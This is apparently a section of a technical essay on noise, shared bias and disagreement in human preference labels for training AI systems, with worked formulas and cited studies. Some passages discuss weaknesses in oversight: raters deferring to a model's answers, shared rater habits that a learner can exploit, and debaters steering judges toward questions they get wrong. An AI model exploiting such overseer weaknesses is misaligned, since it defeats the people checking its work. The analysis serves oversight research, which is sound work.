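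Some published agreement figures are too high because the developers removed disagreement before measuring it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for over 40,000 comparisons. They collected three to five ratings of each pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. With five yes-or-no votes, at least three always match, so keeping the three that agree best would produce perfect agreement even if raters voted at random. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the unfiltered ratings for two similar datasets and found weighted kappas of 0.27 and 0.39. The questions and raters also differed, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

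### Errors that raters share

The formula compares raters only with each other, so it misses errors they share. Suppose all raters hold the same mistaken belief about 20 per cent of items, and each also slips independently 10 per cent of the time. They agree 82 per cent of the time, so the formula gives a flip rate of 10 per cent, but 26 per cent of their labels are wrong. A learner that follows these labels learns the shared belief and makes 20 more mistakes per hundred rounds than a policy that is always right. Adding raters who share the belief doesn't correct it and makes it look better supported.

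Unless we assume that raters err independently, their disagreement gives only a minimum for their error rate. When two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to limit how accurate the weaker expert can be. It cites an agreement rate of 80 per cent for more than 5,000 human judgments in MT-Bench, a benchmark for chatbots. Two raters who agree that often have an average error rate of at least 10 per cent, but it could also be 40 per cent.

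Trusted labels allow a rough check of whether raters err independently. In *Play Favorites* (2025), trained annotators were right 91 per cent of the time on average, judged against 210 examples labelled by a more expert team. If three such annotators erred independently on yes-or-no questions, all three would agree 75 per cent of the time. Across the whole dataset, they agreed 81 per cent of the time. Shared errors would raise agreement in this way, but so would differences in difficulty between questions, and the accuracy and agreement figures come from different samples.

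*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that, over three rounds of evaluating language models' answers, its evaluators tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. A learner can exploit a shared habit like this by adding references.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied what happens when raters know the answer given by the system they are checking. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The procedure for each question had three steps.

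1. Participants stated how confident they were in each answer.
2. They saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they knew to be right most of the time but not always, and revised their confidence.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final judgment.

The model was right on 75 per cent of the questions, and participants finished at 74 per cent, about what they would have scored by copying it. When the model was wrong, doing research still increased participants' average confidence in its answer, though by less than when it was right. In their written explanations, participants often treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. A second group, which also received the model's suggestions for what to research, finished at 73 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. For the questions the model got wrong, subject experts thought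 only 39 per cent of these suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Errors of this kind are far from independent flips. The same twelve wrong answers misled many participants, and the direction of each error depended on what the system said. If overseers defer completely to a system, they agree with each other perfectly but approve its right and wrong answers alike, so the signal factor J is zero. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outscored both people and models working alone. They suggest that participants may often have answered what they knew and deferred on the rest, a strategy that provides no oversight once the model knows more than they do. They caution that their own results cover only simple forms of assistance, and that expert judges might do better.

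Collecting more opinions doesn't settle whether raters agree because the label is correct or because they share a bias. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI judges, therefore assigns probabilities to both explanations and updates them as new judgments arrive. Tests of whether an AI judge can replace human raters have the same problem. *AltRA-Test* (2026) points out that a language model that repeats people's mistakes agrees with their labels, so it scores well on any test that uses those labels as the reference.

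### Asking again, or asking something else

Random and systematic errors call for different remedies. The theory of debate makes this precise by reducing a long argument to small questions for a human judge and modelling each answer as a random draw from a distribution. If the judge answers a question correctly 80 per cent of the time, asking eleven times and taking the majority reduces the error rate to about 1 per cent, provided the errors are independent. If the judge reliably gets the question wrong, repetition doesn't help, and the debate has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

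One proposal for handling systematic error assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater defends a claim, and the opponent may overwrite the judge's answers to any questions it chooses, up to a share ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited ability, the first can win only with an argument that still holds whichever answers the opponent overwrites.

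The share ε depends on which questions are counted. Debaters trained to win may steer towards unusual questions, so a judge who errs on 1 per cent of ordinary questions could err on most of the questions in a debate.

It is also unclear how to measure ε when many of the important questions have no known answers. If developers know which questions the debates will produce, they could pay teams of experts to spend longer on a sample and compare the experts' answers with the judge's. They could also raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lower it slightly, but this would make the system competitive without ensuring that it is safe. The questions relevant to a single claim may also be a tiny fraction of all questions, in which case the opponent could overwrite every answer that matters and still stay within the limit.

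Real overseers make both independent and shared errors. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in training signals. It leaves open whether pooling raters' judgments, weighted by their confidence, would improve alignment. Pooling should reduce independent errors, but it should reduce shared ones only if better-informed raters are also more confident.

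### High agreement can hide the hard cases

Even when errors are independent, the formula underestimates the flip rate if some items are harder than others. Suppose raters always judge 80 per cent of items correctly and toss a coin on the other 20 per cent. They agree 90 per cent of the time, which implies a flip rate of 5 per cent and a regret multiplier of 1.12. The actual average flip rate is 10 per cent, and labels on the hard items carry no information. If the learner can't work out the hard items from the easy ones, it makes about ten more mistakes per hundred rounds than a policy that is always correct, however long it trains.

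The underestimate occurs because agreement depends on the average of (1 − 2ρ(x))², where ρ(x) is the flip rate for item x. The square root of this average is never smaller than the average of 1 − 2ρ(x), so the implied flip rate is never above the true average. Differences in skill between raters don't cause an underestimate. If developers pair raters at random and all items are equally hard, the formula gives the raters' average flip rate exactly.

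Rare cases are easy to miss in the same way. On one check in *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. Their agreement was 99.5 per cent, but kappa was zero, because two people who accept nearly everything would agree that often by chance. If a few of the items had deserved rejection, we couldn't tell from these figures whether either annotator could spot them.

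Difficulty varies in practice. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the study kept the ratings of five. These five disagreed mostly about whether one answer was clearly better, and much less about which one was. In 63 per cent of their disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both raters picked a winner, the average kappa was 0.68, which would mean a label multiplier of about 1.5.

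An overseer's flip rate can also rise as the learner improves. In *GDPval*, experts agreed most when they compared human work with that of weaker models, whose output was easier to tell apart from a professional's. As a model's work approaches the human standard, the differences become harder to judge. An agreement rate measured at the start of training may therefore overstate agreement at the end.

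### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied why raters disagreed in two datasets of comparisons between chatbot replies. MultiPref has four ratings for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of 12,000. In 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, raters preferred different replies and not all of their preferences were slight. The researchers developed a list of causes from 100 such pairs in each dataset, then classified another 50 from each to test how consistently they could apply it. A disagreement could have several causes.

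| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row looks much like labelling error, since raters can overlook a mistake or disagree about how much it matters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and not simple noise. But the samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of about 0.6. They also inferred the causes from the replies without asking raters to judge the same pairs again, so a preference for the shorter reply could be a lasting taste or a passing impression.

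Asking the same person twice helps to separate noise from disagreement among raters. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two replies to each of several questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One reply drew on stored information about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68 per cent of the time, or 74 per cent if their first preference had been strong and 59 per cent if it had been slight. If random flips caused every change, a self-agreement of 68 per cent would imply a flip rate of 20 per cent. But with only 75 comparisons, the regret multiplier could be from about 1.3 to 2.6, and some of the changes may have been to a tie.

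Developers can combine agreement within and between raters. Suppose each rater has a settled opinion that they misreport at rate ρ, and on each item a share m of raters hold the minority opinion. Then, writing "self" for one rater asked twice and "pair" for two different raters,

2a(self) − 1 = (1 − 2ρ)²

2a(pair) − 1 = (1 − 2ρ)² (1 − 2m)²

If raters agree with themselves 82 per cent of the time and with each other 68 per cent of the time, ρ is 10 per cent and m is 12.5 per cent. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes slipping duplicate items into annotators' work to monitor their consistency, which would show how often raters agree with themselves. But a rater who makes the same mistake both times looks the same as one with a settled opinion, so m includes lasting errors as well as differences in taste.

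Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings express no settled opinion. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 0 to 100, they found 44 cases where one person had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply. They classified 57 per cent of these as "non-attitudes", where the content gave no basis for a preference. One rater scored the same routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 32 per cent, raters seemed to form a preference on the spot, depending on which consideration came to mind, and 9 per cent looked like confusion about the task. These percentages apply only to the inconsistent ratings.

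Ratings also depended on wording. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 17 per cent of the differences in score exceeded 30 points. An error that depends on wording recurs whenever the same wording does, so it is not fresh noise.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and that removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. They take this as evidence against symmetric noise, but symmetric noise could produce a similar pattern. Random answers pull the average rating of a clearly harmful prompt towards the middle of the scale, and someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent. The changed verdicts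 still matter in practice, because small groups of raters often decide the labels developers use.

Some disagreement also arises because raters lack knowledge or care. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowd workers and language models with human coders on 20 texts from each of 14 papers. Crowd workers' agreement with the coders was 0.20 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, and the language models' was 0.33. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) checked 108 passages that crowd workers had marked as containing errors or propaganda and found only 45 per cent of the annotations fully correct, although the workers had passed a qualifying task.

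A learner can partly allow for raters' missing knowledge by modelling it. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the standard preference model for how well each judgment is likely to match what the annotator values. In its tests, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. The adjustment requires some knowledge of where raters are unreliable, just as the corrected loss requires the flip rates.

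### When there is no single right answer

We have assumed so far that every item has a correct label, which raters may get wrong. But for many requests, reasonable people want different answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963.

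Twenty Malaysians judged replies to 107 prompts on local topics. For each prompt, three of them marked each of three replies as acceptable or not. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two replies won majority support, so choosing a single winner discarded a reply that most raters accepted. On its own, this figure is weak evidence of cultural differences, since raters accepted 65 per cent of all replies. If each had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported replies. The raters' written reasons are better evidence. In some of them, a rater defends a rejected reply from a coherent local point of view.

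The regret theorem still applies in such cases if the target becomes the average judgment of a population of raters. Suppose a share η of the population would approve of an answer, and define the answer's loss as the share who would not, 1 − η. If developers draw one rater at random from the population for each judgment, the rater disapproves with probability 1 − η, so the recorded loss is an unbiased estimate of this average loss without any correction. Exponential weights therefore has the same regret bound for the average loss as it has with clean labels, however often raters disagree.

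The same labels fit both interpretations. If 70 per cent of raters prefer one reply, perhaps everyone should prefer it and 30 per cent chose wrongly, or perhaps 30 per cent really want the other one. The learner behaves identically in either case, but its regret bound is 2.5 times as large under the first interpretation, because choosing the wrong reply counts as a full mistake instead of a difference of 0.4 in average approval.

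Population averages can be stable even when individuals disagree. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected people's preferences about where advertisements appear in chatbot replies, repeatedly split the ratings into random halves, and estimated the preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates had a reliability of about 0.97. A stable average can still be the wrong target, because a bias that most raters share would be just as reproducible.

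A good average also doesn't satisfy everyone. If 51 per cent of people prefer one style of answer, a learner that can't tell users apart gives that style to all of them. Yes-or-no votes also don't record how strongly people feel. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians that split 49 to 48 per cent on whether to keep privileges for Bumiputera, mainly Malays and other indigenous groups. Two respondents chosen at random would agree about half the time, which under the formula is the same as pure coin-tossing. But 73 per cent of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65 per cent of respondents from East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. The result of training on such judgments depends mainly on which raters the developers recruit.

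A reward model could preserve these divisions by predicting the share of people who prefer each answer. But Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one reply about as strongly when raters were split as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual rating. A model they designed to predict a distribution of rewards for each reply was better at identifying pairs of replies that divided raters.

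### Three votes, or three times as many items?

Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 judgments, and each item has one correct label. The developer can collect three votes on each of 1,000 items, or one vote on each of 3,000. At a flip rate ρ of 30 per cent, the majority of three independent votes is wrong with probability 3ρ²(1 − ρ) + ρ³ = 21.6 per cent, which reduces the regret multiplier from 2.5 to 1.76. Single votes leave the multiplier at 2.5, but labelling three times as many items divides the bound on average regret by √3, which has the same effect on the bound as reducing the multiplier to 1.44.

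If one vote has signal factor J, the majority of three votes has signal factor (3J − J³)/2. Three votes on one item are therefore worth ((3 − J²)/2)² single votes on different items, or at most 2.25. The middle columns below compare the bound on average regret with the bound for 1,000 clean labels.

| Flip rate | One vote, 1,000 items | Majority of three, 1,000 items | One vote, 3,000 items | Single votes that three votes are worth |
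|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.06 | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 1.67 | 1.26 | 0.96 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 2.50 | 1.76 | 1.44 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 5.00 | 3.38 | 2.89 | 2.2 |

Others have reached the same conclusion for related problems. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that a developer who wants to find the better of two classifiers should label more items once each rather than fewer items repeatedly. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) recommends the same for training when examples are cheap and workers are accurate enough.

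A majority vote also wastes information, because it treats a 2–1 split like a unanimous verdict. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) show in *How many labelers do you have?* that methods using every individual label can learn faster than methods using aggregated ones, provided they model the labelling process correctly. Aggregated labels are more robust when that model is wrong.

Repeated votes are worthwhile when items are expensive relative to judgments. If an item costs as much as C judgments, one vote on a new item costs C + 1 and three votes cost C + 3. Three votes are better value once C exceeds about 1 at a flip rate of 30 per cent, or about 4 at 10 per cent. In *GDPval*, paying a professional to complete a task cost about $361 on average and grading a model's attempt cost $86, so C is 4.2 if every comparison needs new human work. That is above the threshold of about 2 at the paper's implied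 flip rate, so repeated votes are better value.

Having several raters vote on each item can also reduce a bias that labelling more items does not. If raters flip 30 per cent of correct yeses and 10 per cent of correct noes, taking the majority of three votes lowers the learner's threshold for approving an item from 67 to 62 per cent. This works only when both flip rates are below one half and the raters' errors are independent. If raters are usually wrong about some kind of item, voting makes those labels worse.

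A developer who trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset has another reason to collect new votes, since the same label errors recur on every pass and each new vote replaces an old label with a fresh draw. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) finds that relabelling lowers the share of wrong labels, and that choosing suspicious items works better than rechecking at random. Some duplication is also necessary to measure agreement, although a small sample of items is enough. Outside the low-stakes setting, one wrong decision can do serious harm, so extra votes on that decision may be worth more than a better average.

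The case for more raters is strongest when developers want to measure the spread of opinion itself. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a budget between items and raters when comparing AI models. According to The Decoder, their simulations based on five real datasets showed that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few for reproducible results. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that the best number of raters rises when the analysis tracks each rater's habits across items, from 9 to 20 for a dataset on toxic language and from 40 to 100 for one on chatbot safety.

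Developers can also spend the money on better raters. If errors are independent flips, ten labels at 10 cents each beat one perfect label at a dollar whenever the flip rate is below about 34 per cent, whatever the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tested these prices on five yes-or-no tasks and found that the best choice did depend on the budget. Buying only cheap labels was best up to $64, a mixture was best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only expensive labels was best above that. One likely reason is that the cheap labels contained systematic errors, which more labels could not average out.
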